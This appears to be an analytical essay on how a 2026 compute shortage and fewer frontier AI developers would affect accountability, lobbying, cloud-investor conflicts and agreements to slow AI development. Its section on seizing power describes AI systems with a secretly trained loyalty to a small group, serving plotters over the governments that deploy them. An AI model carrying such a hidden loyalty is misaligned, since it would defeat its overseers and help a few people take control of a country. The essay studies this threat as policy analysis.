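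Rivals are also imperfect watchdogs, because they may exaggerate and have little reason to expose a practice they share. Competition can spread such practices, since a developer that sees others cutting corners may feel it has to do the same. But Forethought also describes "races to the top," in which developers examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible and build safer products. Customers reward safer products only if they can tell which ones are safer, so this incentive works better for everyday failures, such as a programming assistant that deletes files, than for rare catastrophes.

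An employee who wants to report misconduct needs somewhere else to work afterward. When Google cut Noam Shazeer's compute, he could move to OpenAI. If only two or three companies trained frontier models, a researcher who fell out with one might worry that the others would not hire a known troublemaker. Governments could protect and pay people who report misconduct, but a researcher who wanted to keep doing frontier work would still depend on those few employers.

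### Governments and lobbyists

A 2026 dispute shows that having several developers does not always restrain a government. The Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its AI. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic had still passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI startup by the time it filed to go public.

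The large commercial market probably made it possible for the company to refuse. The effect of the number of developers is harder to judge. A government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses, so the refusal may not stop whatever the company objected to. A refusal by a sole supplier would be a far more serious obstacle, but the government would have a strong reason to take control of that company. Three or four developers might be few enough for the government to pressure them all, but enough that no single refusal would matter.

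Consolidation could also make lobbying easier because each developer would receive a larger share of the benefit, an argument usually credited to the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose that weakening a safety law would save the industry $600 million and that the campaign to weaken it costs $150 million. Six equal developers would save $100 million each, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If there were only three, each would save $200 million, enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

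Six companies can share the cost of lobbying through a trade association, so this effect may be small. The loss of disagreement within the industry may matter more. Developers of open-weight models have a strong reason to oppose a law against publishing weights, while a closed competitor might welcome one. If a shortage drove out the open-weight developers, legislators would hear mostly from companies with similar interests. Forethought suggests that a government could bar a centralized project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. Such a ban would be much harder to impose on three private companies, at least in the United States, where the Constitution protects corporate political speech.

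With fewer developers, it would also matter more who controls each one. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and together with employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that, according to the filing's exhibits, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. This would mostly concern Anthropic's shareholders if the company were one of twenty frontier developers, but if it were one of three, a handful of people would control about a third of the field.

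### How a small group might seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could help a few people take over a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, that check would disappear. A head of state might openly deploy AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at a developer might train a secret loyalty into systems that an army or a ministry later used. Or a small group might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

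The first step, in which AI replaces people who could refuse, depends on how capable AI is and how far governments rely on it. Having more developers would not prevent that step, and competition for military contracts might make it happen sooner.

Whether AI systems are openly loyal to a head of state depends mainly on law. If the law let a president require that military AI obey the president alone, six suppliers could all comply. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that a supplier's refusal would slow the president down only if the other suppliers were not good enough to replace it.

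Secret loyalties are where the number of developers matters most. Suppose that an army divides its AI systems equally among its suppliers and that a plot needs more than half of them. The plotters would have to corrupt a single supplier if there were only one, two if there were three and four if there were six. If each supplier had an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the plot would have a 1 percent chance of succeeding with one supplier and about 0.03 percent with three. A fall from six suppliers to three would therefore give up little of this protection, and a fall to one would give up all of it. (The army would have to use several suppliers in practice. If it bought everything from the best one, the existence of others would help only insofar as their engineers could spot the hidden loyalty.)

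Whether a developer has sole access to powerful AI depends on how far ahead of the others it is. A developer with a two-year lead over five competitors has capabilities that nobody can match, while three developers at the same level have no such advantage over each other. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. If that worked much better for whoever started first, the leader could pull away from five competitors as easily as from two.

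This concern conflicts with the safety argument for having fewer developers. In some race models, a large lead is good because the leader has time to take precautions, but the same lead would give the leader's owners power that nobody could match. A shortage that left two or three well-matched developers would make sole access to the most capable AI less likely but would do little to reduce the pressure to rush. If it left a single developer far ahead, there would be less pressure to rush, but sole access would be more likely. Which outcome is worse depends on whether misaligned AI or misuse by its owners is the greater danger, and estimating the number of developers would not settle that question.

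### What outside researchers can check

Teams made up only of academics were becoming rarer in compute-intensive research well before the 2026 shortage. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, an early 2024 survey by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that this was especially true of research on large general-purpose models. Academics increasingly studied models that companies had already trained and released. Besiroglu and colleagues warned that influential models would get less outside scrutiny as a result.

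*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) gives more recent figures. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia. In a survey of academic AI researchers that year, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Training compute for notable models doubles roughly every five months, so a researcher whose equipment stays the same falls behind by a factor of about 28 in two years.

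Even if all four GPUs were H100s, running them for a year at 40 percent of their nominal 8-bit speed would perform only about 10²³ operations, or one five-thousandth of the total used to train Grok 4. But a researcher can examine a frontier model without training one. Anyone with an account can test a closed model's answers. To examine a model's internal workings, a researcher needs the weights and enough memory to hold them. Four standard H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, while the 750 billion parameters of Z.ai's GLM-5.4 would take about 375 gigabytes even if compressed to four bits each. A typical academic would therefore struggle to run one of the leading open-weight models without borrowing equipment.

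Other evidence suggests that research influence doesn't depend on compute alone. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers using more compute received more citations, but found no strong link between compute and whether researchers worked in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from papers at leading conferences on language processing. These findings are encouraging for academics who want to publish influential work, but they don't bear much on accountability, because a widely cited paper about small models can't establish whether a company's claims about its largest model are true.

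Outside researchers also depend on the companies they study. *After the Award* (2026) looks at ten programs that give academics access to advanced AI or the compute to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic run six of them, and two more distribute credits for Claude or Google's cloud. Marciniak worries that this dependence steers researchers toward topics that suit the provider's platform. The dependence may also discourage criticism, though a list of programs can't show whether it does.

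Consolidation would make this existing gap harder to work around. Today, a researcher whom one developer turns away can study another's models. The loss would be much greater if the developers that publish weights left, since nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Investors that are also suppliers and competitors

A company can own part of an AI laboratory, supply its compute and compete with it at the same time. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain private documents about three such relationships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI, Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic and Google's $2.55 billion investment in Anthropic. All three investors also develop their own models.

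The laboratories promised to spend a large part of this money on their investors' clouds. One contract reportedly committed Anthropic to spending $4 billion with Amazon over five years. The investors got rights to a share of revenue or profit and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in important decisions. The laboratories got money, discounted compute and a way to reach the investors' business customers.

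The investors also learned about their competitors. Depending on the partnership, they received technical knowledge, revenue forecasts and details of how the laboratory developed its models, and the partners could place engineers in each other's offices. One internal document mentioned the risk of an investor "cloning" its partner's research. The cloud companies also sell access to many other developers' models, so they can see which kinds are popular. At least one compared how much customers used its own models and other developers' models, and used the results in business decisions.

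A cloud company has less reason to withhold compute from a laboratory if it owns part of that laboratory. Suppose that refusing to supply chips would reduce the laboratory's profit by $4 billion, and that $1 billion of this would go to the cloud company's own laboratory as customers switched. If the cloud company has no stake in any outside laboratory, it gains by refusing when it would have earned less than $1 billion from renting out the chips. If it owns 12 percent of the laboratory, which Rijo reports is the cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, refusing would also reduce the value of its shares in the laboratory by $480 million. It would then gain only if the rent would have earned it less than $520 million.

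A stake in one laboratory makes the cloud company more willing to refuse chips to others. If it refuses chips to a laboratory in which it has no stake, and $2 billion of that laboratory's lost profit goes to the partner it partly owns, the cloud company gains another $240 million, so it would refuse even if renting to that laboratory would have earned it as much as $1.24 billion. Investments by cloud companies may thus protect prominent laboratories while making smaller ones more vulnerable.

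The FTC's documents show that small developers couldn't get enough compute during an earlier shortage. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed bursts of compute but couldn't commit to long contracts. An internal document also included a complaint that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts, which encouraged hoarding. This is stronger evidence of unequal allocation than most of what is public about 2026, because it comes from a supplier's own records. But it doesn't show that anyone withheld compute to harm a competitor, because a cloud company with no laboratory of its own might also have preferred customers who signed long contracts.

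The FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and their private information ends in September 2024. Some terms have since changed, and OpenAI can now use other clouds. In other respects the ties have become closer. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, has also become a lender to Anthropic through $42 billion of notes that cover chip rent. The notes' 9 percent interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, so the debt would grow to about $65 billion if the full amount were outstanding for five years.

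### Whether consolidation would outlast the shortage

Developers that leave during a shortage may not return when it ends, because starting again costs more than carrying on. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and share it equally. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, six can afford it. If a shortage doubles that cost to $20 billion, only three can.

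When the cost falls back to $10 billion, there is again enough revenue for six developers. But a newcomer also has to build a team, win customers and work out methods that the survivors already know. Suppose this adds the equivalent of $5 billion a year to its costs. A fourth developer would enter, because a quarter of the market is worth $15 billion. A fifth would get only $12 billion and stay out, so the shortage would permanently reduce the number of developers from six to four. If entry added nothing, all six places would fill again, and if it added $10 billion, no newcomer would join the three survivors.

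Existing customer contracts don't yet seem to be a large barrier to new developers. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers that pay for what they use, and that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 2 percent of the $475 billion or more that Anthropic had committed to spend on cloud computing. The company has been trying to secure longer commitments by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. If many accept, fewer customers will be free to switch to a newcomer in 2028, however good its model is.

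Some customers will stay even when no contract requires it. A business that has adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products can't easily switch, and switching gets harder over time. AI laboratories face the same problem as customers of cloud providers. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its software to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later.

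Money probably protects the leaders more than customer loyalty does. A developer with Anthropic's $131 billion on hand could fund several bad years, whereas a newcomer might be unable to train another model after one bad one. The leaders have also reserved compute for well after any plausible end to the current shortage. If they have reserved too much, newcomers might benefit. Anthropic owes the minimum payments that Sean counted whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would have a reason to rent some out, though perhaps not to a promising competitor.

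Skilled AI teams are hard to replace. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood a method for training large language models. When Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, they took people with rare skills out of independent companies. But those people can leave again if somebody will pay for their compute. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

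The leading developers have overtaken one another often enough that no company's position looks secure. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but said the lead "could be fleeting" and called a winner-take-all market unlikely. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI the next quarter. These changes are good evidence against a permanent monopoly but weak evidence that newcomers can enter the market, because the same few companies keep trading places.

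The 2023 shortage is a rough precedent. Developers reported waiting months to rent accelerators from the major clouds, and one said renting was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. The field still grew, and by late 2024 more than a dozen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. But by then Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had stopped pursuing frontier models independently, and none of them is among the leaders now. New developers replaced them when a frontier model cost far less to train, so a long shortage at today's costs would probably have a more lasting effect on the field.

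### Access rules and antitrust remedies

One way to limit the power of a few developers is to make them share access to their models. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap API access to nearly its best models. A regulator would have to decide which models are close enough to the best, set a price, and check that outside customers got the same speed and reliability as the developer's own products. During a shortage, it would also have to decide who goes without, because guaranteeing access doesn't increase the supply of chips.

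A stronger rule would make the leader sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Buyers would then start at most tenfold behind in effective compute. By the earlier formula for a follower's lag, that is about 9 months at recent growth rates, but 20 months if a shortage stops compute from growing. Competitors would therefore get much older models during a shortage, when they would need the most help. The rule would also require a reliable way to measure effective compute, and buyers with good enough security to prevent theft of the weights.

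Access for researchers is cheaper to arrange. A server with eight H100s, enough to hold a compressed GLM-5.4, would cost about $190,000 a year at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. A government could easily afford hundreds of these. Access to closed models would also require a law that makes developers admit qualified researchers, lets somebody other than the developer choose them, and protects them from losing access after an unflattering result. Marciniak argues that researchers need enough capacity to test claims and identify risks without relying on the companies they evaluate, but have no general right to unlimited compute.

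Regulators could address conflicts of interest at cloud providers by requiring equal treatment of rival laboratories and a barrier between employees who handle customers' information and those who build competing models. They would need continuing access to private contracts of the kind the FTC examined. Equal treatment is also hard to define when one customer reserves a million accelerators for ten years and another wants fifty for a month. A ban on bulk discounts might raise prices for everyone and discourage the long contracts that help finance new data centers.

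Antitrust law allows more drastic remedies, such as forcing a cloud company to sell its stake in a laboratory or breaking up a developer. Enforcers would have to define the market and prove harm to competition, using evidence from many companies outside the FTC's study. They would also have to be willing to bring the case. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the significance of the FTC's report under the Trump administration as uncertain, since the study dates from the Biden administration.

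A breakup during a compute shortage could leave fewer viable developers. In the earlier example of six developers, where a frontier training run needed 8 units of compute, splitting the leader's 30 units would create two viable developers, but splitting the developer with 10 units would leave two that were too small to train a frontier model. Forcing investors to sell their stakes could also cut off a laboratory's funding unless other investors replaced them.

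A narrower remedy would cover deals like those of 2024, in which large companies hired the leaders of small ones without a formal merger. Regulators could treat such a deal as an acquisition if the small company stopped competing afterward. They would need clear legal authority and a rule for distinguishing these deals from ordinary hiring, which is also how new laboratories get their staff. If a startup has already run out of money for compute, its researchers may just leave one at a time if regulators block the deal.

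## Whether fewer developers would agree to slow down

Race models mostly describe how fast developers go when each decides for itself. Another argument for consolidation is that three developers could agree to slow down where six could not, because fewer parties would have to trust and watch one another. Economic theory and experiments partly support this. But a small group can still fail to cooperate if its members are unequal or can hide what they are doing, and even two developers may prefer to race.

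### When a bargain among rivals holds

The standard theory comes from price-fixing. Suppose that $n$ equal firms share a fixed profit $\Pi$ in every period. A firm that cheats, by slightly undercutting the agreed price, takes the whole profit once. The others then compete so hard that nobody earns anything again. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar in the next period, including the risk that there won't be a next period. Keeping the agreement pays if

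$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta} \ge \Pi, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

For an agreement to hold, the discount factor has to be at least 0.50 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.83 with six. With more firms, each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more of its rivals' profit to take by breaking the agreement, so it has to care more about the future to comply.

The condition assumes that everyone notices cheating after one period and that the punishment is total and permanent. If cheating stays hidden for $k$ periods, the cheater keeps the whole profit for that long, and the requirement becomes $\delta^k \ge 1 - 1/n$. Suppose developers value a dollar a year from now at 45 cents, mainly because the race has an even chance of being over by then. Two developers could keep an agreement if they detected cheating within about 10 months. Three developers would need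 to detect it within about six months, and six developers within about three months.

It also assumes equal firms. A firm with a share $s$ of the profit keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor $\delta$ is at least $1 - s$, so the smallest member has the strongest incentive to cheat. Among the five developers with the most compute in December 2025, SpaceXAI had about 10 percent of the group's compute. If they had shared profits in proportion to compute, SpaceXAI would have needed a discount factor of 0.90, higher than six equal firms would need. A shortage that left three developers with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent would therefore make an agreement harder to keep than among six equal ones, unless the larger developers gave the smallest a better deal.

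### Experiments with small groups of firms

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) tested in the laboratory how the number of firms affects cooperation. Participants played firms in fixed groups of two to five and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. A group that cooperated perfectly would have produced 49.5 units in total. If each firm maximized only its own profit, the total would have been 66 units with two firms, about 74 with three, 79 with four and 82.5 with five.

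Some of the pairs colluded and held output below 66 units. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as selfish firms would. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced almost 99 units, the output at which profits disappear.

Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier studies with two new experiments on 368 people in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*. They found that collusion declined as the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. Earlier research had not clearly shown a difference between three firms and four. These results suggest that going from six developers to three would help unspoken cooperation only a little, and that most of the benefit would come from going from three to two.

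The number of participants matters less when they can talk. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), groups of two, four, six or eight firms set prices with and without a chat window. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, especially medium-sized ones, and groups that had talked kept colluding after the experimenters closed the chat. AI developers already discuss slowing down in public, so five or six of them may be able to agree on more than the experiments without communication suggest. However, participants in these experiments played for small sums and could see the results of every round.

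### Why research speed is harder to agree on than prices

Rivals can see a price cut within hours, but a developer can train a better model for months before outsiders know. A firm that undercuts a cartel loses its advantage once the others match its price, whereas a developer that breaks an agreement to slow down keeps what it has learned. Firms that punish a price cut with a price war lose money, but developers that punished a defector by resuming the race would expose themselves to the danger they had wanted to avoid.

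Unlike a cartel member that cheats, which harms only its rivals, a developer that speeds up also increases its own risk of catastrophe. If it considers the danger great enough, it may hold back even if the others don't threaten to retaliate.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. Each can develop at any speed from zero to one and change speed at any time. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. There is no danger until one firm's capability moves ahead of safety. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at rate $\lambda$. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing at the same speed as safety.

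In an invented example with two firms, let $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$ a year, and suppose that $\lambda$ does not depend on how far ahead of safety the leader is. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, or 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. If the leader slows alone, it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$, or 20 points, because its rival keeps gaining on it. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile once the disaster rate exceeds 5 percent a year, and slowing alone once it exceeds 20 percent.

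The table compares four disaster rates at a discount rate of 15 percent. Each firm's value is a multiple of its current annual profit, and the firms start tied at the safety threshold.

| Disaster rate while ahead of safety | Both race | Both pace | Longest detection delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 14.3 | 10 | pacing never holds |
| 6% a year | 9.1 | 10 | about 8 months |
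| 10% a year | 6.7 | 10 | about 40 months |
| 25% a year | 3.3 | 10 | any delay |

If the annual chance of disaster is 2 percent, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no reason to agree to slow down, and reducing the number of firms would not change that. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so the public might see the choice very differently. A 2 percent annual chance amounts to an 18 percent chance of disaster over a decade.

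At 6 or 10 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless would only fall behind by slowing down. The two can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing, and each believes the other's threat. At 25 percent, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

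Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 2.5 and 10 percent.

Hidden capability undermines restraint when pacing depends on the threat of retaliation. If a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, the firm can race unnoticed until then and keep its lead even after the rival responds. With a disaster rate of 6 percent, pacing fails if this delay in detection is longer than about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the research organization METR, could shorten the delay.

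### Trust and the number of rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent and the danger comes only from developing new technology, not from using existing technology. If firms see at once when a rival stops, the race ends by a definite point. This holds for any number of firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and that the last one left will also want to stop.

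If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing, which makes disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

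Trust is a better argument for having fewer developers than the price-fixing condition is. Suppose each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of being willing to stop if the others do. A developer with one rival can be 90 percent confident that the rival would stop too. With two rivals, its confidence that both would stop falls to 81 percent, and with five rivals, its confidence that all would stop falls to 59 percent. The paper analyzes trust only for two firms, so the extension to more is an inference. A compute shortage would improve these odds only if it forced out the developer least willing to stop.

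Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers suggest that both men see their companies in the middle range of the model, where each would slow down if it could rely on the other to do the same.

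### What the White House Accord covers

Calls for such an agreement grew during 2026. By July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development. In September, Amodei called for slowing capability development so that safety research could catch up. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

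The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covered safety oversight rather than a slowdown. President Trump and six companies (Nvidia and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed it on September 29. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

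The accord originally had no dates. In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are due to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

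The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan applies his race model to the accord and concludes that it would not slow them down, because each would gain as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could still reduce risk by getting laboratories to do more safety work. But in his main scenario, the fivefold increase in safety work described earlier lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute. If there were also a common limit on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

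A much weaker limit would also help. If a common rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, the best such rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent without any extra safety effort. In this scenario, a one-year delay therefore does slightly more than a fivefold increase in safety work. (The model can't show how well audits would work in practice. They may, for instance, uncover a specific flaw that more time alone would not.)

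Six companies, five AI developers and a chip supplier, signed the accord within weeks of Amodei's call, so the number of parties evidently did not prevent agreement on audits. An audit puts a company at little competitive disadvantage as long as its rivals are audited too. A limit on the speed of AI development would restrict what the companies compete on, and they did not agree to one.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

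In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on capability, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

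OpenAI measures its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would not cross the first limit until they could monitor their models' behavior to an agreed standard.

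On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost." This is a rare case of a leading developer stopping without a formal agreement, though the pause was temporary.

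Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and two objections. First, each laboratory measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores can't be compared. Second, a limit on perplexity would restrict only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Laboratories could respond with more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they reward a model for good answers. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path."

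His figures support the second objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and the difference arose after pretraining. Similarly, when US regulators set airline fares before 1978, airlines competed by offering more frequent flights and better meals instead of lower fares.

The first objection matters more for detecting cheating. A laboratory that scores itself on code nobody else can see could report any score it liked. A common test would help, but a secret test needs someone trustworthy to run it, and a public one could leak into training data. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks, while Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators embedded in the laboratories. Consolidation would leave fewer laboratories to inspect but wouldn't settle what inspectors should measure.

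### Antitrust law

Competing companies may also break the law by agreeing to slow down. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

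US courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason," which weighs harm to competition against benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this more lenient standard to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. The accord's signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards," which fits the description of standard-setting fairly well. A limit on capability is harder to defend because customers would pay the same money for worse models than they might otherwise get.

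Consolidation could create an antitrust obstacle to an agreement. Under the rule of reason, courts usually require more justification from companies with more market power. A slowdown agreed by three developers that dominated the market would probably look more suspicious than the same agreement among three of twenty, even though it would do more for safety. A law that limited every developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing with one another. It would also bind any developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

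### How a compute shortage would affect an agreement

No agreement on research speed has yet been through a compute shortage, so the effects of scarcity can only be inferred. Some of them would help, because a developer trying to break an agreement by building an enormous new cluster would struggle to keep it secret. Frontier developers buy so much compute that they leave a public trail of leases, power contracts and stock market filings. When supply is tight, rivals can also find out from suppliers or brokers who is looking for more.

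These records show how much compute a developer has, but not how the developer uses it. A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, would occupy about 80,000 H100s for three months at 40 percent of their nominal speed. That is less than 5 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and the error in that estimate could be several times the size of the run. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records to tell a secret training run from ordinary work.

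A compute shortage might make a secret training run a little easier to notice. When every chip is busy, a developer has to take compute for the run from customers, who may complain about slower service or lower usage limits. In 2026, however, developers imposed such limits because demand was high, so rivals could easily attribute the effects of a secret run to high demand.

Scarcity could also make slowing down cheaper. A developer that cut back on research could sell the freed capacity to customers, who pay more for it when compute is scarce. This would reduce the loss for a company like Anthropic, which owes its cloud suppliers large minimum payments whether or not it trains anything.

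Fear of losing supply, however, makes a slowdown harder to agree on. A developer that gave up reserved chips during a slowdown might be unable to get them back if the agreement collapsed, so it would probably keep them. Its rivals would then have reason to keep theirs, because it could switch a large fleet to research within days. The startups that rented more servers than they needed in 2026 already behaved this way without any agreement. An agreement might therefore have to cover the compute that developers hold as well as the compute they use for research.

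### Developers outside the agreement

A small group of developers can agree to slow down and still fail to reduce the danger if a developer outside the group keeps going. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead. A leader can safely wait for a follower to catch up if the follower then slows down too. If the follower keeps going, it becomes the new leader and the danger returns.

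Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December. If Moonshot kept up its pace, it would overtake the American leaders in about three months if they stopped, or about six if they slowed to half speed.

These estimates are probably too low, because Moonshot has relied on distilling American models, and copying a model is unlikely to take a developer far beyond it. The earlier formula for a follower's lag implies that an outsider with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need about 9 months to match a frozen frontier, or 20 months if a shortage stopped its compute from growing. Scarcity may therefore help an agreement more by slowing outsiders than by reducing the number of members. This advantage would be temporary and would disappear if the outsider were a well-supplied American company or a government.

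The leaders of the United States and China have begun to discuss some kind of limits on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and China's account said that people should always control AI. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes both statements and notes that Trump gave no details. Neither statement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

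Whether the two countries could go further depends partly on how they see the race. People who favor racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

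Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because racing increases the risk of losing control of AI and might provoke a preventive war, and building AGI first may not give a country lasting dominance. If the payoff from racing alone were, say, 2 instead of 4, a country would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Racing might still make sense against an opponent that was certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible, partly because each country's behavior influences the other's.

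For the same reason, American developers could agree to slow down only while outsiders remained a certain distance behind, and to speed up again if the gap closed. That would protect them from being overtaken and give Chinese developers a reason not to press ahead. It would also require a way to measure the capability of other companies' unreleased models, and Kaplan's exchange with OpenAI shows that the American laboratories do not yet have one even for each other's models.
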